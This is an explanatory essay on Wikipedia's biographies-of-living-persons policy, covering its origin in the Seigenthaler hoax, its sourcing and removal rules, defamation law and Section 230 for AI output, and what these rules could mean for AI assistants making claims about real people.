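# Wikipedia's rules for claims about living people as a model for AI assistants

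## How Wikipedia came to have special rules for living people

Wikipedia is a free online encyclopedia that volunteers write and edit. Since December 2005, its English edition has had a separate policy for statements about living people, called "Biographies of living persons". The policy applies to every page of the site, not only biographies. Editors need better sources for statements about living people than for most other statements, and they remove doubtful ones before discussing them. The policy gives extra protection to people who have never sought public attention. People can also email a team of volunteers to complain about statements made about them.

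AI assistants and the AI summaries at the top of search results also make statements about living people. Some are false and damaging, and in 2025 and 2026 courts began to deal with lawsuits over them. Wikipedia's editors have worked on a similar problem for two decades, mostly in public, leaving a long record of which rules they tried and why.

### How Wikipedia works

Almost anyone can edit a Wikipedia article, and readers normally see the change at once. Every earlier version stays in the page's history, so editors can compare versions and restore an old one. Every article also has a talk page, where editors argue about what the article should contain.

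The volunteers also draft Wikipedia's policies in open discussion and enforce them on one another. Some volunteers, called administrators, can delete pages, lock them against editing and block users. An Arbitration Committee of experienced editors decides disputes that others have failed to settle. The non-profit Wikimedia Foundation runs the servers and leaves nearly all decisions about content to the volunteers.

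In December 2005 the English Wikipedia had 862,326 articles, according to the legal news service Out-Law, and it relied on whoever happened to read a page to catch its errors. Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, had said in a television interview that volunteers corrected mistakes within minutes. That is believable for a page with thousands of readers, but errors on the page about John Seigenthaler lasted much longer.

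### The Seigenthaler case

Seigenthaler was a retired newspaper editor who had worked for Robert Kennedy in the early 1960s. On 26 May 2005 someone without a Wikipedia account created a short article about him. It falsely linked him to the assassinations of both Kennedy brothers and added, "Nothing was ever proven." Three days later a volunteer corrected the spelling of "early" and changed nothing else, and nobody edited the article again for almost four months.

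On 23 September, after the accusation had stood for 120 days, an unregistered editor replaced the text with a proper biography and noted that the previous entry had been "bogus". *Retired journalist complains about false biography* (2005), in Wikipedia's community newspaper The Signpost, reported that the new text was copied from the website of an organisation Seigenthaler had founded. A volunteer rewrote it on 24 September to avoid a copyright problem.

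Any reader could still find the old versions in the page's history. Seigenthaler contacted Wales, and an administrator deleted them, on 7 October according to The Signpost and on 5 October according to Seigenthaler. The figure people usually repeat, 132 days, counts the time up to that deletion and comes from Seigenthaler's USA Today column of 29 November, *A false Wikipedia 'biography'* (Seigenthaler, 2005). The reference sites Answers.com and Reference.com, which copied Wikipedia automatically and without checking, kept showing the false text for about three more weeks.

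Seigenthaler also tried to find out who had written it. Wikipedia had recorded only the author's IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection, which belonged to a customer of the telephone company BellSouth. BellSouth would not name the customer without a subpoena. To get one, Seigenthaler would have had to sue an unknown defendant, and he chose not to. Daniel Brandt, a critic of Wikipedia, then traced the address to a delivery company in Nashville by sending the firm a fake business inquiry and checking where the reply came from. On 9 December a manager there brought Seigenthaler a letter of apology, which said that he had meant the article as a joke on a co-worker and had thought Wikipedia was a "gag" encyclopedia. The manager resigned, and Seigenthaler urged the company not to accept the resignation. Page's *Author apologizes for fake Wikipedia biography*, in USA Today,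 noted that by then Wikipedia also had an article about the prankster, which described him as "an American businessman who posted a hoax on Wikipedia." The later policy discourages biographies like this one, about a person known for a single foolish act.

Wales said nobody caught the hoax because no other Wikipedia article linked to the page, so it got no traffic, according to a news report excerpted in Slashdot's *Wikipedia to Restrict Creation of Articles*. The Signpost reconstructed the links and found a few, including one from the article on Robert Kennedy. Either way, the page had few readers, and Wikipedia depended on readers to correct errors.

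The first response was to limit who could create and edit pages. On 5 December, Wales announced that people without accounts could no longer create pages on the English Wikipedia, "as an experiment" (Snow and Ta bu shi da yu, 2005, *Article creation restricted to logged-in editors*). They could still edit existing ones. Later that month, according to The Signpost (2006), the site introduced semi-protection, a setting that stops new and unregistered users from editing a particular page.

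Neither measure would probably have helped Seigenthaler. Anyone could quickly register an account under an invented name, and Brandt pointed out that this would make hoaxers harder to trace, since the IP address had been the only clue in Seigenthaler's case. Semi-protection works only on pages that someone is already worried about. The Signpost's *The Seigenthaler incident* (2006) quotes Wales as saying, a year later, that the limit on page creation "did not achieve the intended effect". A developer proposed lifting the limit in 2007, but the editors reached no consensus and it remained in force, according to an account on Wikimedia Phabricator, where Wikipedia's programmers track their work.

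### No information before false information

The more lasting response was the biographies of living persons policy, which governed what people could write. Editors created it on 17 December 2005, eighteen days after Seigenthaler's column. Much of its character comes from two messages that Wales sent to a Wikipedia mailing list the following May, under the subject line "Zero information is preferred to misleading or false information". The policy's notes still quote them.

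In his message of 16 May 2006, Wales wrote that editors should "aggressively" remove unsourced information, especially negative information about living people. Editors who doubted a sentence usually attached a "citation needed" tag, which flags the sentence but leaves it in place. In his message of 19 May, Wales asked them not to do this with an unsourced statement that would be libellous if false: "Please just remove the statement and ask a question on the talk page."

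This went against the way many Wikipedians thought about their work. In the view they call eventualism, every article is permanently unfinished, and a bad one does little harm because somebody will eventually improve it. That seems right for an article about a moth, but a bad article about a person can do damage before anyone fixes it, for example if an employer reads it while considering that person for a job. The policy now explicitly excludes eventualism from biographies, which must be fair to their subjects at all times. In August 2006, at the movement's annual conference, Wikimania, Wales described people who still answered such worries with "it's a wiki" as "falling by the wayside".

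### The argument over "do no harm"

Removing unsourced statements does not protect people from harmful statements that are true and sourced. In 2007 editors argued over articles about people known for a single incident. Many of these people were children who had been kidnapped, abused or murdered, or who had been born with rare medical conditions. Others had become famous without choosing to, such as a Chinese teenager whose photograph strangers had altered and shared as a joke. The press had covered many of the cases, so better sourcing could not settle whether an encyclopedia should have pages about these people.

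Some administrators deleted the pages. Other editors contested the deletions, but The Signpost's *Admin restored after desysopping; dispute centers on suitability of certain biographies* found that few of the articles were restored. Some of the names became redirects, so a reader who looked up a victim was sent to the article about the crime. One administrator proposed a team to find the subjects of dubious biographies and ask what they thought of the articles. Others objected that contacting the subjects might hurt them further.

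The Arbitration Committee decided the dispute on 2 July 2007 in *Requests for arbitration/Badlydrawnjeff* (2007), a case named after an editor. All eleven arbitrators who voted agreed that articles can affect their subjects' lives and should respect their subjects' basic dignity. By nine votes to two, the committee passed a principle headed "Do no harm", which required only that if editors question whether material about a living person is appropriate, it stays out until they decide to include it. By nine votes to one, the committee also let any administrator delete a biography if every version of it seriously broke the policy. Those who wanted the page then had to show that it complied.

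According to Wikipedia's essay on avoiding harm, editors considered making "do no harm" a general rule while they were developing the policy. They rejected it because it conflicted with neutrality, their duty to represent fairly all significant views that reliable sources have published. Judging by the rule alone, I think they were right. An accurate sentence about a politician's fraud conviction harms the politician, but a biography without it would mislead readers. The policy kept the procedural part of the idea, so editors must weigh possible harm and keep disputed text off the page while they are still arguing about it.

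### The board's resolution of 2009

Volunteers on one language edition had done all of this work so far. In April 2009 the Wikimedia Foundation's board of trustees took a position for all language editions. Michael Snow, who had co-written the 2005 report on page creation, announced on the foundation's mailing list that the vote had been unanimous.

In the Wikimedia Foundation's *Resolution* (2009), the trustees began by noting that Wikipedia articles had come to rank near the top of the results for almost any search, so an employer, neighbour or colleague who looked someone up was likely to find one. They thought volunteers coped fairly well with crude vandalism and self-promotion. They were more worried about persistent, deliberate smears, which are hard to recognise, and about articles on people "who are only marginally well-known", which editors neglect and which improve slowly or never.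 The Seigenthaler case had raised the same problem three and a half years earlier.

The board asked for four things. Every language edition that describes living people should have a policy calling for special attention to neutrality and verifiability. Editors should consider dignity and privacy, especially in articles of passing or marginal interest. The community should look into new technical ways to assess edits and let readers report problems. Anyone who complains about how a Wikimedia site describes them should be treated with "patience, kindness, and respect". The board used the word "urges" throughout and set no deadlines or measure of success, so volunteers continued to set the practical rules.

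### What the policy contains

By May 2024 the policy had grown long, and it applied to more than a million articles about living people, as well as to talk pages, images, usernames and the one-line notes that editors attach to their changes. Its central rules cover contentious claims, which are statements about a person that someone has challenged or is likely to challenge, whether flattering or not. These claims need a good published source, and editors may not support them with court records or with blogs by anyone other than the subject. Any editor should immediately remove a contentious claim if its source is missing or poor, and anyone who wants to add or restore it has the burden of evidence. The policy also covers privacy (home addresses, birth dates, the names of relatives), low-profile people known for one event, and people accused of crimes but not convicted. Editors should be lenient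 with subjects who clumsily edit their own articles, and subjects with serious concerns can email Wikipedia's volunteer response team. Administrators can enforce the policy by locking pages, blocking users and deleting articles.

### The law of defamation and Section 230

Seigenthaler's column was partly a complaint about American law, and the same law now matters to the companies that build assistants.

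Defamation is a false statement of fact that damages someone's reputation, and written defamation is usually called libel. In the United States, a plaintiff generally has to show that the defendant made a false statement about them to at least one other person, that it did harm (which courts presume in some kinds of case), and that the defendant was at fault. An opinion that implies no false facts is not defamation. Repeating someone else's false accusation generally counts as defamation, even with an attribution, and a newspaper that prints a libellous letter can be liable along with its writer.

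How much fault a plaintiff must prove depends on who the plaintiff is. Since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the Supreme Court has required public officials to prove actual malice, and it soon extended the requirement to other public figures. Actual malice means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, for instance by publishing despite serious doubts, and has little to do with spite. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the Court allowed states to set a lower bar for private individuals, and most settled on negligence, the failure to take the care a reasonable person would have taken. The Court reasoned that public figures can usually get a hearing for their reply and that most of them chose a public life with its risks. Some people count as public figures only for one controversy they stepped into and remain private in everything else.

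Wikipedia's editors make a similar distinction between well-known and low-profile people, although their test is about press coverage and the legal test is about fault.

Seigenthaler, a prominent editor, would probably have counted as a public figure. That would hardly have mattered in a suit against the author of the hoax, who knew the accusation was false because he had made it up. But Seigenthaler did not know who the author was, and he could not realistically sue the organisation that ran Wikipedia. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, courts may not treat the provider of an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. The author of a libel is still liable, but the host does not become liable by carrying it, or by deleting some posts and leaving others up. Congress passed the law in large part so that websites could moderate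 without becoming responsible for everything they missed.

The Foundation therefore faced little risk of paying damages in an American court for what volunteers wrote, though the volunteers could be sued. The living-persons policy cites both legal and ethical reasons, but people pushed for it in 2005 mostly out of embarrassment and conscience.

An assistant is in a different position, because Section 230 protects a company only for information that comes from "another" provider. The statute counts as a provider anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* (Goldman, 2026) quotes a decision in which a court applied those words to a data company that sold dossiers on people, and held that the company was itself a provider of the dossiers. When a model composes a sentence about a real person, it is hard to name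 anyone outside the company who wrote it. A developer can argue that its model only rearranges what other people have published, much as a search engine shows an excerpt. That argument has some force when the model closely paraphrases a real article, but very little for a fabricated claim, a false statement that the model generated without any source, because it has no other author.

Most lawyers who have written on the question lean against applying Section 230 to the output of generative AI. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* reported that no court had explicitly done so, and argued that none should. The law professors Volokh and Bambauer (2026), in *Can AI Libel You?*, also hold that the section does not protect text that an AI system generates. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) summarises an article by two of the firm's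 lawyers, who say courts have become more reluctant to apply the section to generative AI, at least when a defendant seeks early dismissal. In March 2026 a federal judge in California considered the section's application to AI advertising tools. Tushnet (2026), in *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says*, reads the ruling to mean that Meta could lose the section's protection because it had offered AI enhancements for advertisements that other people used in a fraud.

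None of this is settled. In July 2026 the Delaware Superior Court's *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026) let a defamation suit over AI output go forward, which means only that the plaintiff may try to prove his allegations. Claims Journal (2026) reported that the judge had postponed the questions that no court had faced before. Techdirt described a temporary injunction in which a Munich court treated Google's AI summaries as Google's own content. Even ordinary hosts have lost some legal protection. In August 2026 a federal appeals court held that Meta could not immediately appeal a lower court's denial of Section 230 immunity, and Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, expects the ruling to make lawsuits longer and costlier.

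The developers of assistants may therefore have a legal reason to be careful that the Wikimedia Foundation never had. A Wikipedia article, however, is the same for every reader and has a public history and a talk page, and a volunteer who deletes a false sentence deletes it for everybody. An assistant writes a new answer for each user. The subject may never see it, outsiders cannot correct it, and the next user may get a different version. A rule about who must justify restoring a deleted sentence has no obvious meaning when there is no page to restore it to, but a rule against using a court filing as the only basis for an accusation could apply to an assistant almost word for word. This leaves open which of Wikipedia's other rules an assistant could follow, and what would have to replace those it could not.

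## What counts as a good enough source for a claim about a person

Of Wikipedia's rules about living people, the sourcing rules depend least on Wikipedia being a wiki. A company whose assistant makes statements about people has to decide what evidence is enough, just as a Wikipedia editor does.

Wikipedia's verifiability policy, which applies to the whole encyclopedia, requires that readers be able to check a statement against something already published. An editor who personally knows that a statement is true still needs a source for it. For a contentious claim about a living person, the source must also be strong, and it must be cited from the moment the claim appears.

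### How an editor applies the test

Suppose an editor wants to add to a living novelist's biography that she plagiarised parts of her first book.

The editor should first ask whether the claim is contentious, as an accusation of plagiarism is. Claims about where someone was born or what prizes they won are normally contentious only if somebody disputes them. Some harmless facts also need a citation. *Citation Needed* (2019), an analysis of how editors decide which sentences need sources, lists private life as one reason to cite, with dates of birth and relationship status as examples. Its other reasons include quotations, statistics and surprising or controversial claims.

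A contentious claim needs an inline citation, a footnote attached to the sentence. A list of books at the end of the page isn't enough, because readers can't tell which book contains the claim. Under Wikipedia's verifiability policy, the cited source is often a specific portion of text, such as a short article or one page of a book.

The source should be secondary and independent. A newspaper article meets both requirements if the reporter compared the two books and asked the novelist for comment. An essay by the writer who accuses her of copying is not independent, because that writer has a stake in the dispute. Editors also look for sources with a reputation for fact-checking. The editors are volunteers who can't interview witnesses, so they rely on people who can and who have something to lose by getting it wrong.

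The editor then has to compare the source with the sentence. If the newspaper reported that two critics had accused the novelist of copying, the biography can state that two critics accused her, but not that she plagiarised. Wikipedia's biographies of living persons policy bars editors from using contentious labels for a person unless reliable sources commonly do, so the biography can't call her a plagiarist just because one columnist did. When good sources disagree, editors may not choose between them. If reliable sources give two different birth years, the biography must give both.

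Finally, the claim has to be relevant. The policy's example is a sentence about a man's "messy divorce". The editor leaves the divorce out unless it matters to the article and a reliable third party has reported it. Even then, the editor drops "messy" and writes only that the couple divorced. Parking fines, unlike plagiarism, are irrelevant to a novelist's career, so even a good source doesn't justify including them.

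The burden of evidence stays with the editor who wants to include the claim, and other editors should remove the claim at once if it fails any part of the test.

### Sources that don't count

Editors may not add a claim about a living person when only tabloids have published it. The policy's reasoning is that if a claim is both verifiable and worth including, better sources will have published it too. Tabloids do sometimes break true stories, but an encyclopedia loses little by waiting for a more careful newspaper to confirm them.

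Self-published material includes blogs, personal websites, social media posts and books that authors publish themselves. Nobody but the author had to approve it, so editors may never use it for claims about a living person unless that person wrote it. A newspaper column called a blog is acceptable if professionals write it and the newspaper has full editorial control, but the readers' comments underneath it are never acceptable.

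Wikipedia also bans court records, even though they look more authoritative than newspapers, because they can be misleading on their own. A complaint that opens a lawsuit contains one side's allegations, and a trial transcript can contain testimony that another witness refuted the next day. The record may even concern somebody else with the same name. A competent reporter would check these things and find out how the case ended, but an editor searching online may stop at the most damaging page. So if another author sued our novelist for copying, the editor can't cite the lawsuit itself as evidence against her. Once a reliable newspaper has covered the lawsuit, the editor may be able to use the court record to add details to the newspaper's account.

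The same ban covers other public documents that editors might use to support claims about someone. To protect privacy as well as accuracy, editors may not use records that contain personal details, such as home values, vehicle registrations and traffic citations.

Gossip is harder to define. Editors should ask whether the source is reliable, whether it presents the story as true, and whether the story, even if true, would be relevant to a disinterested article. They should be wary of anonymous sources and of "weasel words", vague phrases like "some people say" that hide who is making the accusation. The policy doesn't ban anonymous sources, and probably couldn't, because good investigative reporting often relies on people the reporter knows but doesn't name.

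Editors also may not combine several sources to imply a conclusion that none of them states. For example, one newspaper might report that a publisher withdrew several novels in March because of plagiarism, and another that our novelist's second book, from the same publisher, went out of print that month. Even if both reports are accurate, an editor who puts them side by side implies that she plagiarized, which neither newspaper reported. A "See also" link to the article on plagiarism at the foot of her biography would imply the same thing without citing any source, and the policy forbids that too.

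This last rule is especially relevant to assistants because an assistant that combines several web pages into an answer can produce a false accusation even if every page is correct.

### The argument over "self-published"

The ban on self-published sources depends on the definition of "self-published", which editors have argued about for years. In January 2025 an editor opened a request for comment on the definition, *Verifiability/SPS RfC* (2025). A request for comment is a formal public discussion that ends with a summary of what, if anything, the participants agreed on.

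Wikipedia editors have disputed whether the website of GLAAD, an American LGBTQ advocacy group that publishes material about named people, is self-published. If it is, editors can't cite it for any claim about a living person other than its authors. If it isn't, they can cite it as long as they judge it reliable and relevant. The same goes for the websites of think tanks, universities and charities.

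Under the existing explanation, material is self-published if no reviewer without a conflict of interest has checked its reliability. One participant objected that this would make the right-wing news site Breitbart self-published, when its real problem is that it's unreliable. Another pointed out that the policy's examples of self-published sources included podcasts, which, read literally, ruled out a series that had named editors and fact-checkers and had won a major journalism award. The footnotes quoted a guide from 2000.

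Participants could choose a narrow definition, under which a work is self-published only if nobody except its authors could have stopped its publication. They could extend that definition to include what organisations publish about themselves. Or they could count nearly everything as self-published except work from traditional publishers, such as newspapers, book publishers and peer-reviewed journals.

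One participant gave the example of Timothy Snyder, a historian whose work on fascism is widely cited by other scholars. Editors could not cite what he wrote about Donald Trump and fascism in a Substack newsletter, and had to wait until The New Yorker published his essay on the topic. Some participants concluded that editors should judge reliability directly and demand stronger sources for more controversial claims.

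That is more sensible in principle but would be harder to apply. Two Wikipedia editors who disagree about a politician will probably also disagree about which of the politician's critics are experts. They are less likely to disagree about whether The New Yorker has an editorial staff. A crude rule that volunteers can apply without settling their political differences is worth having even if it excludes some useful newsletters, at least for claims that could damage someone.

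Bri, Smallbones and Soni (2025) reported in *Latest news from Centralized discussions* that participants agreed somebody should rewrite the section on self-published sources, but did not agree on the wording. The discussion covered only what "self-published" means, so it left the ban in place. Wikipedia's deprecated sources page lists outlets that editors should almost never cite. It includes decisions from 2025 and refers readers to the rules on self-published sources, including the special rule for living people.

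### What people publish about themselves

That special rule exists because people are often the best source on themselves. The novelist's own website is a perfectly good source for where she studied. Editors can use such material on five conditions:

- It isn't unduly self-serving, so she can't be the source for her own importance.
- It makes no claims about other people.
- It makes no claims about events that don't directly involve her.
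- Nobody could reasonably doubt that it is authentic, which rules out an account that might be an impostor's.
- The article doesn't rely mainly on sources of this kind.

A post from a verified account in which someone mentions turning 50 that day may be enough to establish their date of birth. A participant in the RfC on self-published sources remarked that editors even accept a social media post in which an accused person denies all guilt. Such a post is good evidence that the person denies the accusation, and editors use it only for that.

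### A politician's alleged affair

The policy includes a worked example that combines most of these rules. Somebody alleges that a politician had an affair. The politician denies it, but several major newspapers publish the allegation and a public scandal follows.

The allegation then belongs in the politician's biography, with citations to the newspapers, even if the politician doesn't want it there. Editors may write that the affair was alleged but not that it took place, and they should report the denial too.

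The newspapers' reports show that the politician was accused and that the accusation became a public matter. They don't show that it is true unless the newspapers did more than report it, however many newspapers there are, because ten of them may be repeating the same former aide. Even saying that the politician was accused requires more than one newspaper, since editors should leave out an allegation if they can't find multiple reliable third-party sources for it. If the politician later confessed and the newspapers reported it, the biography could presumably state the affair as a fact.

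Anyone who summarises the biography and drops the word "alleged" therefore turns the permitted statement into the forbidden one. Category names, the labels that group Wikipedia articles together, can't include a qualifier like "alleged", so editors have to be stricter about categories that suggest a bad reputation than about sentences that do the same.

Careful wording doesn't remove the legal risk either, because according to the policy, repeating a defamatory claim is grounds for a lawsuit in many countries. The example is also about a politician, and editors follow stricter rules for low-profile people and for accusations of crime.

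### How editors rate news outlets

All of this assumes that editors can tell a reliable newspaper from an unreliable one. They argued about the same outlets for years, and in 2017 they tried to settle the matter for one of the most disputed, the British tabloid the Daily Mail.

After a formal discussion, Wikipedia editors decided that the Daily Mail was generally unreliable. *Wikipedia editors ban 'unreliable' Daily Mail as source* (2017) reported that they cited its "reputation for poor fact-checking, sensationalism, and flat-out fabrication". A later thread in *Reliable sources/Noticeboard/Archive 280*, from the page where editors discuss sources, quotes the decision. It was that editors should generally not cite the paper, especially when better sources exist, that they should not treat its coverage as evidence that a person deserves an article, and that the software should warn anyone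 who tries to cite it.

Some participants objected that the Daily Mail may once have been more reliable, and that singling it out left other poor sources alone. According to BetaNews' *Wikipedia bans use of Daily Mail as a source*, the editors who closed the discussion accepted that the paper may have been more reliable in the past but expected this to matter very rarely, and they left other outlets for separate discussions. Those discussions followed, and editors reaffirmed the Daily Mail decision in 2019.

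The procedure is now called deprecation. According to Wikipedia's deprecated sources page, it mostly saves time by recording what editors had already concluded. A program undoes most links to deprecated outlets added by unregistered users or accounts less than a week old. More established editors see a warning, which they can dismiss. Editors can still cite the Daily Mail for its own views, although headlines called the 2017 decision a ban, and they are supposed to review old citations one at a time. Only blacklisting, which editors use mainly against spam, stops people from saving a link.

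Since 2018 editors have collected their verdicts on sources in a table called the perennial sources list. The five ratings are generally reliable, no consensus, generally unreliable, deprecated and blacklisted. Some outlets have different ratings for different topics or periods. Editors rate the technology site CNET as generally reliable until October 2020 but generally unreliable from November 2022, when it began publishing AI-generated articles full of errors.

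The ratings seem to change what editors cite. Baigutanova, Myung and colleagues (2023), in *Longitudinal Assessment of Reference Quality on Wikipedia*, studied the English edition from 2010 to 2020 and found that deprecated and blacklisted sources made up less than 1% of references throughout. The median lifetime of such references fell by more than two thirds between the year before editors listed the source and the year after. The main analysis left out the Daily Mail and The Sun because editors had debated both so often, so the result describes less contested outlets. Biographies were among the topics with the highest share of these bad sources, despite the stricter policy. That may be because the outlets with the worst ratings write so much about people.

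The list also leaves much undecided. It covered 880 websites when *What did Elon change?* (2025) compared Wikipedia with Grokipedia, the encyclopedia written by xAI's model Grok. On Wikipedia, 12.7% of citations went to generally reliable sources, 2.9% to generally unreliable ones and 0.04% to blacklisted ones. The remaining 84% or so went to sites with another rating or none, where editors have to use their own judgement. By Wikipedia editors' ratings, Grokipedia cited generally reliable sources less often (7.7%) and generally unreliable ones more often (5.4%).

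Editors in most other languages have even less guidance. As of May 2023, only 12 language editions had such a list, according to *A Comparative Study of Reference Reliability in Multiple Language Editions of Wikipedia* (2023), and editors actively maintained only six of them. The Persian list covered 14 websites.

### Are the ratings politically biased?

Many conservatives think Wikipedia's list of source ratings is politically biased. When Wikipedia's editors deprecated the Daily Mail, an editorial in The Times suggested that they disliked the paper's opinions more than its errors. In 2019 they deprecated several outlets that supported Donald Trump, including The Epoch Times and The Daily Caller, and complaints from the American right grew. In 2025 the Media Research Center, a conservative American group, called the list a blacklist biased against conservative outlets. Other critics complain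 that nobody knows who the volunteer editors are or who vetted them.

The objections don't come only from conservatives. In 2024, Wikipedia downgraded the Anti-Defamation League, a Jewish civil rights organisation, to "generally unreliable" on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict after a two-month discussion among 120 editors. The League called this part of a campaign to delegitimise it, and more than 40 Jewish organisations criticised the decision.

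Defenders reply that editors distinguish bias from unreliability. In 2010 editors decided that Fox News was politically biased but generally reliable, and they later downgraded it only for politics and science. They rate The Wall Street Journal and The Daily Telegraph, which both lean right, as generally reliable, and they have deprecated left-wing outlets such as Occupy Democrats and The Grayzone. They still rate the Anti-Defamation League as generally reliable on antisemitism when Israel and Zionism are not involved. Editors hold these debates in public and archive them.

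These replies show that editors don't simply mark down everything on the right, but they don't show that the ratings are fair. If right-wing outlets published more falsehoods, an unbiased group of editors would produce a lopsided list, but a biased group might produce the same one. To tell the two apart, someone would have to count errors independently and check whether outlets with similar error rates got similar ratings. The political scientist Sverrir Steinsson has argued that as Wikipedia took firmer positions against pseudoscience and conspiracy theories, editors who were more sympathetic to such material, or more conservative, tended to leave. If so, earlier ratings helped determine which editors rate sources now.

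If Wikipedia's source ratings were politically biased, allegations would more easily enter the biographies of politicians whom the favoured newspapers dislike, because an allegation is included when several reliable newspapers publish it. Some large conservative newspapers are rated reliable, which limits the damage, since they will usually publish a well-founded accusation against a left-wing politician. A company that gave its assistant a list of trusted outlets would face the same complaints, and unless it published its reasons, it couldn't respond by pointing to a public archive of debate as Wikipedia can.

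### How often the citations hold up

An article in a reliable newspaper is a good enough source only if it supports the sentence that cites it. Readers seldom notice when it doesn't, because only about 0.3% of visitors to a page click on a citation, according to earlier research that Baigutanova and colleagues mention.

In *How Grounded is Wikipedia?*, Walden, Ricci and colleagues (2025) checked whether the claims in 1,485 Wikipedia biographies were supported. They used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to split sentences into single factual claims, nearly 50,000 from the introductions and 100,000 from the main text. The model then checked the main-text claims against the publicly accessible sources that each sentence cited and found no support for 26.5% of them. Introductions often have no footnotes, so the model checked their claims against the rest of the article and found no support for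 19.3%.

The researchers tested the model on 160 claims that they also judged themselves. They agreed with one another only moderately, scoring about 54 on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement. Adding the model's judgements raised the score to about 65, so the model was about as consistent as the people were on a task that people find hard.

A claim counted as unsupported may still be true. Many of the articles rely heavily on books and paywalled journalism that the researchers couldn't check, and some of the missing evidence is surely there. But they checked only sentences that had a citation, and they suspect the rest would be less well supported. Their sample also includes dead people, to whom the living-persons policy mostly doesn't apply, and the unsupported claims they describe in introductions are mainly routine facts such as dates and places of birth. The study is good evidence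 that Wikipedia's editors are careless about sourcing such facts. It doesn't show how often accusations lack support, which is the problem the policy is mainly meant to prevent.

*Improving Wikipedia Verifiability with AI* (Petroni, Broscheit and colleagues, 2022) gives an older, more alarming figure that calls for even more caution. It reports that 41.3% of 136 closely examined citations had no evidence for the claim. But these citations already looked doubtful. The researchers' program had found a source that it scored higher, and paid annotators had seen no evidence in the one passage they read from the cited source. On closer reading, about 30% of the 136 sources fully supported the claim. People and programs that check a citation by reading only an excerpt should expect false alarms like these.

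### Circular reporting

A citation can also be accurate and still provide no evidence for a claim. Suppose someone adds a false, unsourced sentence about the novelist to Wikipedia. A journalist reads it and repeats it in a newspaper profile of her, and another editor then cites the profile in a footnote. The sentence now has an inline citation to a reputable newspaper that supports it word for word, but the newspaper's only source for it was Wikipedia.

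Wikipedia's biographies of living persons policy warns editors that a newspaper may have copied a claim from Wikipedia, but gives them no procedure for detecting this. Editors can use the page history to check when the claim first appeared in the Wikipedia article. If it was there before the newspaper published its profile of the person, the newspaper may have copied it.

Checking several sources doesn't protect against error unless the sources are independent of one another. While the false biography of John Seigenthaler was still on Wikipedia, a reader who also checked the two reference sites that copied it would have found three matching accounts, all written by the same anonymous person. Assistants can also spread claims from Wikipedia, because developers use it both to train language models and to supply them with facts when they answer questions, as Walden and colleagues note. A journalist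 may then repeat a claim from an assistant without knowing that it came from Wikipedia. If the assistant made the claim up, an editor who later doubts the journalist's article will have no page history to check, because the claim first appeared in an answer that only the journalist saw.

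## Removing doubtful claims before discussing them

Editors often disagree about whether a source is good enough, and the argument can last for weeks. If the claim is contentious and about a living person, it stays off the page while they argue.

### How a removal works

Wikipedia's biographies of living persons policy lets any reader delete a contentious claim that fails the sourcing rules. If somebody adds an unsourced sentence to a novelist's biography accusing her of plagiarism, a reader can click "edit" and delete it without an account, permission or evidence that the accusation is false.

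Editors can use a standard talk-page notice to explain why they removed something and under what conditions it may return. The policy covers talk pages too, so they have to word the discussion carefully. An editor who finds a damaging article and isn't sure whether to use it should link to it, say only that it contains serious allegations, and ask whether Wikipedia should summarise them.

If the author puts the sentence back unchanged, anyone can take it out again. On other topics, an editor who undoes other people's work on one page more than three times in 24 hours can expect a block, even if they are right. This three-revert rule is meant to stop edit wars, but it doesn't apply to removing poorly sourced contentious claims about living people. Relying on the exemption is risky, though, because editors disagree about what it covers. Under the policy, editors in such a dispute should take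 it to a noticeboard instead. In clear cases, administrators can lock the page or block whoever keeps restoring the claim, even if they have been editing the article themselves. In less clear cases, they should ask an administrator who hasn't edited the article to handle it.

An editor who wants to restore the accusation has the burden of evidence. They can find a better source, or rewrite the sentence so that it claims no more than the source does, and other editors then judge the new version. To restore the original text unchanged, they need agreement first. If editors don't reach agreement, or no one discusses the claim, it stays out.

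The burden of proof belongs on the editor who adds an accusation because that editor has a much easier task. They presumably read the accusation somewhere and can quickly cite it. A novelist accused of plagiarism can't easily prove that she never copied anything, and a stranger defending her has even less to go on, since newspapers don't report the absence of plagiarism.

If a whole page consists of unsourced attacks and has no better earlier version, an administrator can delete it before discussing it. The administrator must be ready to explain the decision, by email if the details are sensitive, and under the policy, objectors should bear in mind that the administrator may know something they don't. That's reasonable when private information is involved, but it also makes a bad deletion harder to challenge.

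### Tagging and waiting

Elsewhere on Wikipedia, editors may also remove unsourced statements that somebody has challenged, but they commonly tag them and wait for a source. The tag warns readers and shows other editors where a source is needed. The text stays in the article, where somebody who knows the subject might see it and add one.

Tagging unsourced articles and waiting for editors to find sources works, but slowly. In March 2026, more than 150 people took part in one of the regular drives to add sources to these articles. According to The Signpost (2026), over 314,000 articles carried the "unsourced" tag fifteen years earlier, and about 39,000 still did when the drive began. In 2006, Wales asked editors not to wait like this with unsourced, damaging statements about living people.

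### How sure should an editor be?

The same editor might sensibly leave one unsourced sentence alone and delete another. A calculation with invented numbers illustrates why, though Wikipedia's editors don't make such calculations.

Let p be the probability that a claim is true. Publishing it is worth B to readers if it is true and costs H if it is false, while leaving it out is worth nothing either way. On average, publishing therefore yields pB − (1 − p)H, which is above zero only when

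p > H / (H + B).

Take an unsourced sentence about where the novelist went to university. Suppose B is 4, and H is 1 because a mistake would be a minor nuisance. The threshold is then 1/5, or 20%. An editor who thinks the sentence is 60% likely to be true should leave it in, for an average gain of 2.

Readers would care more about the accusation of plagiarism, so let B be 10, but a false accusation could end her career, so let H be 190. The threshold is then 190/200, or 95%. An editor who is 90% sure should still leave the accusation out, because publishing it would gain 9 and lose 19 on average. If that editor's judgement is accurate, nine out of ten claims they are 90% sure of are true. A removal rule that works as intended will therefore remove many true statements, and finding some of them doesn't prove that the rule is too strict.

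The formula leaves out a good deal, and the main practical problem is that no editor knows p. A stranger who reads an anonymous sentence on a web page has almost nothing to estimate p from, and the novelist's fans and enemies would estimate it very differently. Under the sourcing rules, editors don't have to agree on a value.

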